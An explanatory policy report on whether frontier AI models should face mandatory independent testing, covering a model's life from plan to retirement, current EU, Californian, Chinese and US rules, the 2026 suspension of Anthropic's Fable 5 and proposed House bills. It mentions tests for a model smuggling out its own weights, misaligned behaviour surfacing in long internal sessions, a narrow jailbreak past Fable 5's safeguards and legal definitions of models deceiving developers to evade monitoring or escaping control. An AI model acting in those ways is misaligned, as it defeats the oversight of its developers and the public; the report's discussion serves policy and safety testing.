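# Mandatory independent testing of frontier AI models: which models, at what stage, and whether it should cover training or only release

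## What is pre-release testing, and at which points in a model's life could it be required?

Pre-release testing means examining an AI model for dangerous abilities, unwanted behaviour and weak safeguards before its developer makes it available outside the company. A tester might try to get the model to break into a computer network or talk a novice through the hard steps of making a pathogen, then check whether a persistent user can get past the refusals its developer trained into it. The debate is about frontier models, which are among the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A small number of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These companies already test their own models and give some outsiders access. Governments and legislators are arguing over whether the law should require a test by an independent evaluator (a government body or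 a private organisation outside the developer), and when in a model's life that duty should start.

The company that builds a frontier model can use it daily for weeks before any customer sees it, so "before release" may cover a long period of internal use. For example, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and published a system card (a developer's public account of how it trained and tested a model) that describes the steps before release in detail.

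### From plan to retirement

A model's life begins when a company decides to train it. At that point an outsider can examine only the company's plans for computing power, data and security, and its forecast of what the model will be able to do, based on smaller or earlier models. No model exists yet to be misused or stolen, but the plans already affect the risk of later harm, for example by setting how well the company will guard the finished model.

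The next stage is the training run, the computation that produces or changes a model's weights. These are the numbers the model learns, and anyone who has them can run it. The run begins with pre-training, the first and largest phase, in which the model learns from an enormous body of data. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists public internet text, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints (Anthropic calls them "snapshots"), which testers can run like any other model. Testers have to interpret the results carefully, because a model fresh from pre-training continues text rather than following instructions, and a poor score may mean only that it hasn't yet been trained to follow them. A thief might still want the weights, since he could continue the training himself. In *Written Testimony of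 Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Anthropic's chief executive named theft from a company's servers among the ways bad actors could obtain powerful AI.

Post-training turns the raw text predictor into an assistant. These later phases of the run include reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training process strengthens the behavior that scores well. The tasks may involve running code and using software tools, so the model can affect outside systems if its training environment is badly sealed. At this stage, testers can examine a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows roughly what someone could get from the model by stealing it or bypassing its refusals, and a version with safeguards, which shows what an ordinary customer could get. Anthropic ran most of its published tests of Mythos Preview on the final version with safeguards, and used the helpful-only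 version for some of its analyses of catastrophic risk.

Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, for purposes beyond testing. Mythos Preview reached this point on 24 February 2026, six weeks before its announcement. Even without a release, a model that writes and runs code on a company's own systems can damage them or leak confidential data. Anthropic had previously let staff use a new snapshot as soon as the tests during training looked acceptable. This time it saw signs of a large jump in ability, so for 24 hours it kept the model out of its agentic tools, in which a model carries out long tasks by itself. A team ran about a dozen quick assessments. For example, it replayed a week of real internal coding requests through the model, and security specialists tested whether the model would smuggle out its own weights. The team found no evidence of coherent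 misaligned goals and recommended going ahead.

The most worrying behaviour appeared after the check, during monitored internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* describes this detail as overlooked. Anthropic says the check missed the behaviour because the failures were rare and arose in long sessions, which its automated tests reproduce badly, and because a small group of testers could not supply the variety of situations that the whole staff did. The company still thinks the check was worthwhile and intends to repeat it. One developer's account of one model cannot settle how long such a review should last, but it suggests that a single short review catches blatant failures and may miss the rest.

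Release means making a model available outside the company, and it can be limited to certain users. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit, without human help, zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws that a software maker does not yet know about) in major operating systems and web browsers. Because this skill helps people who attack software as well as those who repair it, Anthropic at first gave access only to partners that maintain important software, and only for cybersecurity work, in a programme called Project Glasswing. External testers, including government organisations, had also examined the model, and Anthropic used their results in its own risk assessment. Anthropic alone decided to restrict access, and it notes that even its voluntary safety policy did not require this. Under a limited release like this one, an outsider could inspect the finished model and also the list of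 partners, their terms of use and their security, because the remaining danger is misuse by a partner or by someone who breaks into a partner's account.

Anthropic said in the announcement, quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, that it hoped eventually to offer models of this class widely, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. General release came on 9 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), the public got Fable 5, with safeguards against hacking infrastructure and questions on sensitive biology, while a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers got Mythos 5 with some safeguards lifted. A test before general release therefore has to cover the whole service, including the filters and monitoring around the model. General release makes large-scale misuse by strangers possible,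 though the developer can still tighten the filters or switch the service off.

Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them and strip out the safeguards with further training, and no one can recall the copies. A check that might prevent the release is therefore useful only beforehand.

Models also change after release. A developer may retrain a model, connect it to new tools or let it use more computation on each answer, but a test result applies only to the version tested. Even after a developer retires a model, its weights may remain in storage, where they could be stolen, and people who downloaded an open-weight model can keep running it.

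### Three separate choices

A law that specifies when a model is tested still leaves open whether the test is voluntary or mandatory, whether the developer or an independent evaluator runs it, and whether the result is only advice or can block the next step. People often conflate these questions, so "mandatory testing" can sound much stronger than the rule it describes.

A law can require testing before release without requiring an outside tester or giving anyone the power to block the release. Suppose a company, Northlight, wants to sell access to its finished model, Lumen, in a country where every developer must test for help with biological weapons before release and file the results. Northlight's own staff could choose the questions, run the test over a weekend and file a page stating that Lumen passed. The company would have obeyed the law, though nobody outside it had tested the model.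 Suppose the law instead required Northlight to give a government institute access to Lumen for thirty days before release, and the institute's scientists reported that Lumen can coach a beginner past a step that normally takes years of laboratory experience. Northlight could still legally start selling access the morning after it received the report, because the institute has no say over release. To prevent that, the legislature would have to add that Lumen can't be sold until a regulator is satisfied.

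Advice still has some value. A government that learns early of a new hacking skill can warn the makers of vulnerable software, and a company that sells a product despite a written warning takes a legal and commercial risk. A voluntary process can also lead a company to withhold a model, as when Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public though no law required it to. Hatheway (2026) objects in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that the public then depends on the discretion of a few executives, and that the next company may decide differently.

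Independence comes in degrees. Hatheway does not count the US government's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as independent of industry, because it works through voluntary agreements with developers and describes itself as industry's "primary point of contact" in government. This standard is demanding and would disqualify almost any evaluator that needs a developer's consent to see a model. But it has some merit, because an evaluator has a reason to be lenient if the developer can deny it access next time. A legal right of access therefore matters for independence as well as for making testing compulsory.

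### How the demand arose

Calls for mandatory testing reached the US Senate in May 2023. Senator Richard Blumenthal said that companies should have to test their AI systems and disclose known risks before release, as SecurityWeek reported, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an agency that would block models able to copy themselves and escape. In *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus recalls that when a senator asked for his most urgent suggestion, he answered "preflight testing". He wanted it to be mandatory, transparent and independent if possible, perhaps like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medicines.

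In July 2023 seven companies promised, under the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. Days later, according to Tech Policy Press's transcript of the hearing, Blumenthal called for a licensing regime and for testing by objective third parties or, preferably, a new public body. Amodei told the same hearing that Congress could go further than the commitments by mandating tests for all models and requiring a pass before deployment. He also wanted tests at regular checkpoints during development, so that developers could deal with a dangerous ability "before training progresses too far". He accepted that strict standards might slow AI development substantially, and said that the science of testing was in its infancy and that it was hard to learn everything bad a model might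 do without deploying it broadly. His last point is a problem for any scheme that relies on one test before release, and it is consistent with Anthropic's experience with its 24-hour review.

Congress did not act on these proposals, and the government instead obtained access by agreement. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), arranged to receive major new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). The agreements were not legally binding (Jackson 2024, *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*). President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office in January 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *White House reportedly considers mandatory government vetting of AI models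 before release*). His administration also reorganised the institute into CAISI. By May 2025 Altman, who had once urged senators to create a licensing agency, was asking them for regulation that "does not slow us down" (Fortune 2025).

Mythos Preview reversed the mood in about a month. Anthropic held the model back, as OpenAI had done in 2019 when it delayed the full version of GPT-2, an early text generator. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Mythos* that OpenAI acted from general caution about a model it did not yet understand, whereas Anthropic was responding to a specific, demonstrated ability to break into software. By 5 May 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched that ability, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), so one company's restraint could no longer contain the problem.

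On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing an executive order and a formal government review of new models (syndicated in The Indian Express as *White House considers vetting AI models before they are released*). People in the industry and the administration said the White House feared the political consequences of a devastating AI-enabled cyberattack and also wanted to know what new models could do for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies. That week two former White House advisers, Dean Ball from the Trump administration and Ben Buchanan from the Biden administration, called on Congress to mandate third-party audits of developers' safety claims. Buchanan also advises Anthropic, according to Tom's Hardware.

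CAISI meanwhile expanded voluntary testing by signing new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, it had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased, and developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed.

Officials disagreed about what a review was for. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke on 6 May of releasing models only after they had "been proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg Government, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Others wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. The executive order of June 2026 took the second approach. It asks companies to give the government access to a model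 for up to 30 days before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026), but does not authorize the government to block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026).

Both camps in the White House placed the review just before release. That timing suits the risk that customers misuse the model, but it is late for preventing theft of the weights or damage by a model the company has already used internally for six weeks. An earlier review would address those risks sooner, but evaluators would see a less finished model and the government would become more involved in private research. The question is at which points, from the first plan for a model to its last modification, an outside check should be required.

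## What must developers do today before training or releasing a model?

As of December 2026, no statute in the United States or the European Union requires developers to get permission before training or releasing a frontier model. The EU requires developers to test their most capable models before putting them on the market, but lets them judge the results themselves. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety plan. In China, developers can't release a public chatbot until officials accept its filing, though the tests mostly concern what the chatbot may say. The US federal government relies on voluntary testing. But ten days after the president signed an order disclaiming any licensing of AI models, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence.

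### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has covered general-purpose models since August 2025, and it places its heaviest duties on developers of models with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model carries this risk once its training uses more than a set amount of computing power. Under Article 55, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave). The developer must also reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. Under the law's recitals, which explain how to read its articles, the evaluation should take place before the model first goes on the EU market, and either internal or outside testers may carry it out.

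Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks after a model reaches the threshold or the developer learns that it will. This duty can begin before training does, because companies book the computing power for a large run well in advance and so usually know early that the model will reach the threshold. The developer can continue training without waiting for the Commission to reply.

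Companies may sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the Act, and its safety and security chapter sets out the details. A signatory runs lighter evaluations during development, at points it sets in advance, such as a given amount of training computation. By the time the model goes on the market, the signatory must give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and why it considers them acceptable. It must also bring in qualified independent evaluators, unless the model is no riskier than a comparable one that has already passed through the process. A signatory is also exempt if it looked for evaluators early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days, and found nobody suitable. This second exception could matter a lot while few organisations have the skills to test frontier models.

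No EU body has to approve the report before the developer releases the model. The Commission's stronger powers apply after release, when it can demand access to the model, evaluate it and require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models.

### California, New York and Illinois

California relies mainly on disclosure. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, requires every large frontier developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the developer explains how it looks for capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, uses outside evaluators, secures unreleased weights, and weighs its assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively inside the company.

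The statute does not prescribe any particular test or any result that would rule out a release. A company only has to run the tests it has promised to run, and it may change that promise if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. The state's Attorney General can sue a company that breaks its own framework for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for Anthropic. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) put the company's private valuation at roughly $1 trillion.

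SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a report before or when it deploys a new model. The report must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which third parties took part. A developer that used no third parties can simply report that. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that similar disclosures in the EU go directly to regulators instead. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party for use, so a limited release like Project Glasswing would count, but lending a model to an evaluator would not.

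SB 53 also covers models that only the developer can use. A large developer's framework must address catastrophic risk from internal use, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, the developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of this risk. These summaries are confidential and exempt from public records requests. They may also arrive late, because a six-week period of internal use, like Mythos Preview's, can begin and end between two quarterly summaries.

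Other parts of the law help the state find out when a company's account is wrong. Developers may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. They must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger, and they may not punish risk staff who report serious dangers to the authorities. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi, 2026), describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while government bodies check their claims. So far the checking is less developed, because SB 53 gives no official the right to run a model to check the company's results. The report concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

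New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks, according to Ziosi. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois' SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028. These go further than disclosure, but a company could still train, use and release a model between audits. California's newer SB 813 deals with private organisations that verify the safety of AI systems.

### China

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a company to complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers general chatbots, and a company cannot launch one until the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, accepts the filing.

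A national standard describes the assessment, which the company may carry out itself or give to a third party. The company compiles at least 2,000 questions on 31 listed risks and tests the model on at least 1,000 of those questions. At least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable. The risks include content contrary to "socialist core values", discrimination, and violations of privacy and intellectual property. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it should answer. The 5 per cent limit prevents a developer from passing by making its model refuse almost everything.

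China's process is therefore compulsory, comes before release and can end in a refusal. But a model could pass it and still be very good at breaking into computer networks, because the standard mainly covers content. The Measures also exempt companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so they don't have to file models they keep in-house.

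### Testing by agreement

The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, tests frontier models before release, but only if their developers agree. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) still consider the British government's role in testing more institutionalised than the US government's.

The American arrangement is based on the White House's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 60 days to build a classified benchmarking process that measures how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would fall outside the definition.

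Developers of covered models may give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model even to "other trusted partners", whom the government can help choose. A developer may also ask whether a model still under development would be covered, and this is the only part of the order that concerns training. The length of the access period was disputed. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) records that the May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reports that the White House abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May.

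The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance. It sets no penalty for staying out of the voluntary framework, though Levi and colleagues warn that companies that stay out may find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, the agencies had finished the framework by the August deadline and were discussing next steps.

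On 29 September the president and the heads of six technology companies signed a further agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, pledged to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, but no court can enforce the pledge.

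The table sets the rules and arrangements side by side.

| Rule or arrangement | Is testing compulsory? | Must an outsider do it? | Must it precede release? | Can anyone block the model? | Does any duty begin in training or internal use? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes, for models with systemic risk | Under the Code, yes, with two exceptions | Yes | Not in advance; the Commission can restrict or recall a model later | Yes: notification, and under the Code, checks during development |
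| California's SB 53 | Only as far as the developer's framework promises it | No | No, but a report is due by deployment | No | Yes: the framework covers internal use, and summaries go to the state |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) and Illinois' SB 315 | Broadly as in California | New York: no. Illinois: annual audits from 2028 | Broadly as in California | No | Broadly as in California |
| China's Interim Measures | Yes, for public services | No, but the regulator reviews the filing | Yes | Yes, the regulator | Rules on training data for public services; an exemption for research not offered to the public |
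| US order of June 2026 and August framework | No | Government access if the developer agrees | Up to 30 days before, if the developer agrees | Not under the order | No, though a developer may ask about a model under development |
| White House Accord | No | The companies pledge to have an external auditor | No legal duty | No | No legal duty |
| UK AI Security Institute | No | Yes, if the developer agrees | Usually, by agreement | No | No |

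### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, one week after the president signed the order and almost two months before the framework was due, so there was no procedure to follow yet. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the US government, the UK institute, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff had still spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and none had found a universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities at once.

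The warning came from Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers had found a way to prompt Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the safeguards. Cai and Haslett (2026), in *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours*, a Politico report based on anonymous officials, write that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with the White House on 11 June. A person familiar with Amazon's side said the administration had asked for feedback. Senior officials, including the Treasury Secretary, then spent about 24 hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, but Amodei resisted.

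At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* reports that Anthropic could no longer give either model to any foreign national, anywhere in the world, without a Commerce Department licence, and faced civil and criminal penalties if it did. The letter gave no reason but cited export control laws, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad and can treat giving that technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, and some of its own employees were foreign nationals, so it switched off both models for everyone.

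Officials blamed the company's conduct. One told Fox Business that Anthropic's "recklessness" in addressing the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Others complained that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and had released Fable 5 without waiting for the clearinghouse that the June order had called for, according to The Decoder's *The US government may be asking Anthropic the impossible*. The complaint about the clearinghouse is weak, because the order gives it the job of finding software vulnerabilities and coordinating their repair, and no role in approving models. The government also worried that Anthropic had given Mythos 5 to partners too closely linked to China, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*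 (2026).

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and had uncovered only minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that no developer can make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that was transparent, fair and based on technical facts. It said this action met none of those conditions.

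Later evidence mostly supports Anthropic on how severe the jailbreak was, though much of it comes from the company. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which the first statement had not mentioned. But every other model the company tried, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who reviewed the Amazon report, thought it showed ordinary defensive work, according to The Coffman Chronicle's *Anthropic and White House Clash Over Fable 5 Restrictions*. She and more than 100 other security experts and executives signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. They argued that the controls took good tools away from defenders while Chinese open-weight models were only months behind.

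The government relented in stages. On 26 June Lutnick allowed more than 100 US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5, writing that "appropriate safeguards" were in place. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and the public regained access to Fable 5 the next day. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported him saying that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. A Commerce Department spokesman defended the episode by saying that the government had resolved its concerns in two weeks.

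Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also interrupts harmless coding work more often. The company says CAISI examined both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised to give officials early access to future models and their safeguards, and to provide staff and computing power for the tests.

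More testing before the launch would probably not have prevented the dispute. Testers had already looked hard for jailbreaks, and Anthropic had said at the launch that people would find some. But there was no agreement on how bad a jailbreak had to be before a model should come off the market. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft scores a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how much effort an attacker needs to use it and how easily others can discover it. A jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to do what older models do freely would score low on added ability, even if it were easy to find.

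### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI tried to avoid such a dispute by involving the government early. It had been previewing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month, and Altman had met with the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The talks had begun before Anthropic lost access to its models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that Altman discussed the release with Lutnick on 24 June. Two days later, OpenAI released the model to only about 20 companies.

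The two accounts of that list differ slightly. Axios wrote that the government had approved each company, and that OpenAI had expected a staggered release but nothing so severe. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says more mildly that the company had "shared" its partners' participation with the government and was starting small at the government's request. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI called the arrangement voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. No order compelled OpenAI to comply, but two weeks earlier Anthropic had declined a request to withdraw Fable 5 and had lost its whole market for the model within a day.

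OpenAI complied with the process but also objected to it, saying that government control of access should not become the long-term default because it kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The restriction applied even though, by the company's own tests, the strongest version of GPT-5.6 had not reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its safety policy. The model had found bugs in the code of two web browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but had not produced a complete working attack by itself. Automated Home dates the broad release to 9 July, less than two weeks after the preview began.

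### Licensing without published criteria

Dean Ball, the former Trump adviser who had called for mandatory audits in May, had predicted trouble when the president signed the order. His essay *What Should Be Done*, written for his newsletter Hyperdimensional while both companies' models were still restricted, argued that the voluntary programme had in practice become a licensing system. Ball now works at OpenAI, which had an interest in the outcome, though he says the essay does not represent the company's view.

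He had warned about catastrophic risks from AI while he worked in the White House, and he agreed with the administration that something had to be done. But he complained that developers could not find out how to obtain approval, because the administration did not know either. Without a standard for deciding that a model was safe enough, officials would keep refusing. They were also badly placed to write one. By his account, senior officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of hiring him, and CAISI's staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the period after Mythos.

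He thought the delay was expensive because a developer earns back much of a model's training cost in the few months before competitors catch up. The delay could also make models less safe, since developers learn which safeguards work partly from large numbers of users. And he thought power would become too concentrated if only the government and about a hundred approved companies could use the best models.

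One part of this prediction was too strong, because officials did not keep refusing until they had a standard. They released Fable 5 within days and did not block GPT-5.6 in July, weeks before the agencies finished the framework, so users got the models after short delays. His main point has held up better. Lutnick's letter of 26 June referred to "appropriate safeguards", but there was no public test that another company could apply to its own model. When the controls ended after 18 days, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) still described the government's role as undecided and the regulation as ad hoc.

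The order's disclaimer offered no protection because it covers only what that section of the order authorises, and Lutnick relied on export control law, which Congress had passed for other purposes. The government could use the same law against a company that had taken part in every voluntary test. The August framework may give officials a firmer basis for their decisions. But the order makes the benchmarking process classified, so a developer outside the programme may be unable to tell in advance whether its model will cross the threshold.

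Anthropic and Ball both concluded that companies need a clear and predictable process. Anthropic wants Congress or another legislature to enact strong regulation that applies equally to every frontier developer. Ball compares the mood with that of the cryptocurrency industry in the early 2020s, when even committed libertarians came to prefer clear regulation to officials' unpredictable use of their power.

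## What would the proposed testing laws require?

Two bills in the US House of Representatives would replace the improvised decisions of June 2026 with a set procedure. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency (NSA) examine each covered model before release. The FRONTIER Act would mostly have outsiders examine the companies that build the models, and would let the Secretary of Commerce stop a model in an emergency. Neither had become law by December 2026.

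### Review by the National Security Agency

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November 2026. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the Commerce Department would write the detailed rules in coordination with the Defense Department, the NSA and other officials. A developer would have to give the NSA access to a covered model before first releasing it, and again before deploying it with substantial modifications. The developer would also have to hand over information about the model's training, safety tests and deployment plans. The NSA would look for abilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons.

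The agency would have 30 days, with one possible 30-day extension, according to New Jersey 101.5's *NJ congressman wants AI safety checks before powerful models go public*. In general, the developer could release the model only after carrying out the NSA's recommendations. But if the government missed the deadline, the developer could go ahead with the release.

The "recommendations" would therefore be close to the conditions of a licence. Gottheimer told CBS News, in *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*, that the government should test new models and say either "This is OK" or "Make these changes". He thinks private testers can't replace the government because they lack the capacity and the security clearances.

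The deadline protects developers from indefinite delay by the agency, which Dean Ball feared. But it also makes the public's protection depend on how many capable testers the NSA can spare. If four companies submitted models in the same month, a dangerous one could reach the market because the agency ran out of time. If models instead had to stay off the market until the agency finished testing, officials could block one by doing nothing. The bill's rule seems easier to defend, provided Congress pays for enough testers.

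The NSA would have a list of dangerous abilities to look for, but no threshold for how much of an ability is too much. The Commerce Department would have to set those thresholds in its rules. The lack of one turned Amazon's report on Fable 5 into a crisis. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes giving government scientists and the defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to publish a scale of hazard levels, with the safeguards that each level requires. The scale would be modelled on the Energy Department's existing categories for nuclear hazards.

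MeriTalk's account mentions no way to appeal a recommendation. A developer could probably sue under the general law on agency decisions, but the case could easily last longer than the model's most profitable months.

As described, the duty begins at release, so a company could use a model internally for as long as it liked before the NSA saw it. The dangers on the NSA's list also come mainly from people misusing a model. Gottheimer and Lawler's separate bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals with models that act against their operators' wishes. It would have NIST write national standards for controlling AI agents.

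### Safety plans, incident reports and licensed verifiers

The second bill's full name is the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act. It began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released on 4 June. Saxena (2026) explains in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that they split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight committees. They introduced the part on frontier models on 23 July with four cosponsors from both parties, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*.

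Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a developer's duties would grow with its size. Every large frontier developer would have to publish and follow a safety plan that covers both release and internal use, much as in California. California lets each company decide how demanding its plan should be, but under the bill a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements.

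As in California, the developer would also have to publish a report on each model by the day of its release and regularly summarize the risks from internal use, but it would send the summary to the federal government. It would have to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Such incidents include the theft of a model's weights and a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe.

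A large developer would have to register before developing a frontier model. The registration form covers only the company's identity, owners and contacts, not the model itself. The bill gives the department no way to reject a company, so registration is not a permit to train.

A large developer would have to hire an outside auditor once a year to check whether it had followed its own plan. The developer and auditor could have no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. "Very large" developers, which have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Under Secretary. This verifier would judge whether the company's plan and safeguards were good enough, and would report to the company and the government at the same time, at least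 every six months. Its work would cover internal use as well as release.

Under the bill, a company passes if its precautions ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering how large and how likely each is. A risk counts as catastrophic if one incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute to the incident in one of a few ways, such as helping someone build a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. Two honest verifiers could apply this standard to the same model and reach opposite conclusions, because nobody has reliable figures for the chance of such an incident or for the benefits of a model that hardly anyone has used. A very useful model could also pass while carrying a risk that most people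 would find alarming.

After each report, the company would have 14 days to tell the verifier what it had done or planned to do about the recommendations. The verifier would then have a week to say whether that was adequate. The bill requires the company to answer the recommendations but not to carry them out, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrections compulsory. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended a sufficient remedy. This gives verifiers a reason to be strict, but the company chooses its verifier, and the bill shields verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes except in cases of wilful misconduct.

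The Under Secretary would have up to 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules. The largest companies would then have a year from the first suitable licence to hire a verifier. A reported rewrite of the bill would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors with little or no human involvement.

### Auditing a company and testing a model

The FRONTIER Act would require "independent audits", as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reports, but the bill does not say that an independent party must test each model before release.

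The imaginary company Northlight, for example, promises in its safety plan to ask its model Lumen 200 questions about dangerous pathogens before any release, and to hold the model back if it answers more than 20 well. An auditor checking compliance would confirm from the records that Northlight asked all 200 questions, that Lumen answered 12 well, and that the right executive signed the form. The auditor could truthfully report that Northlight had followed its plan, even if the questions were so easy to find in textbooks that they revealed nothing about Lumen.

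A verifier assessing whether the plan was adequate should notice the bad questions and might tell Northlight to replace them with tasks that biologists consider hard. But the verifier could reach that conclusion by reading documents and interviewing staff, without testing Lumen. To learn whether Lumen could coach a beginner through a difficult laboratory step, someone would have to try to get it to do so.

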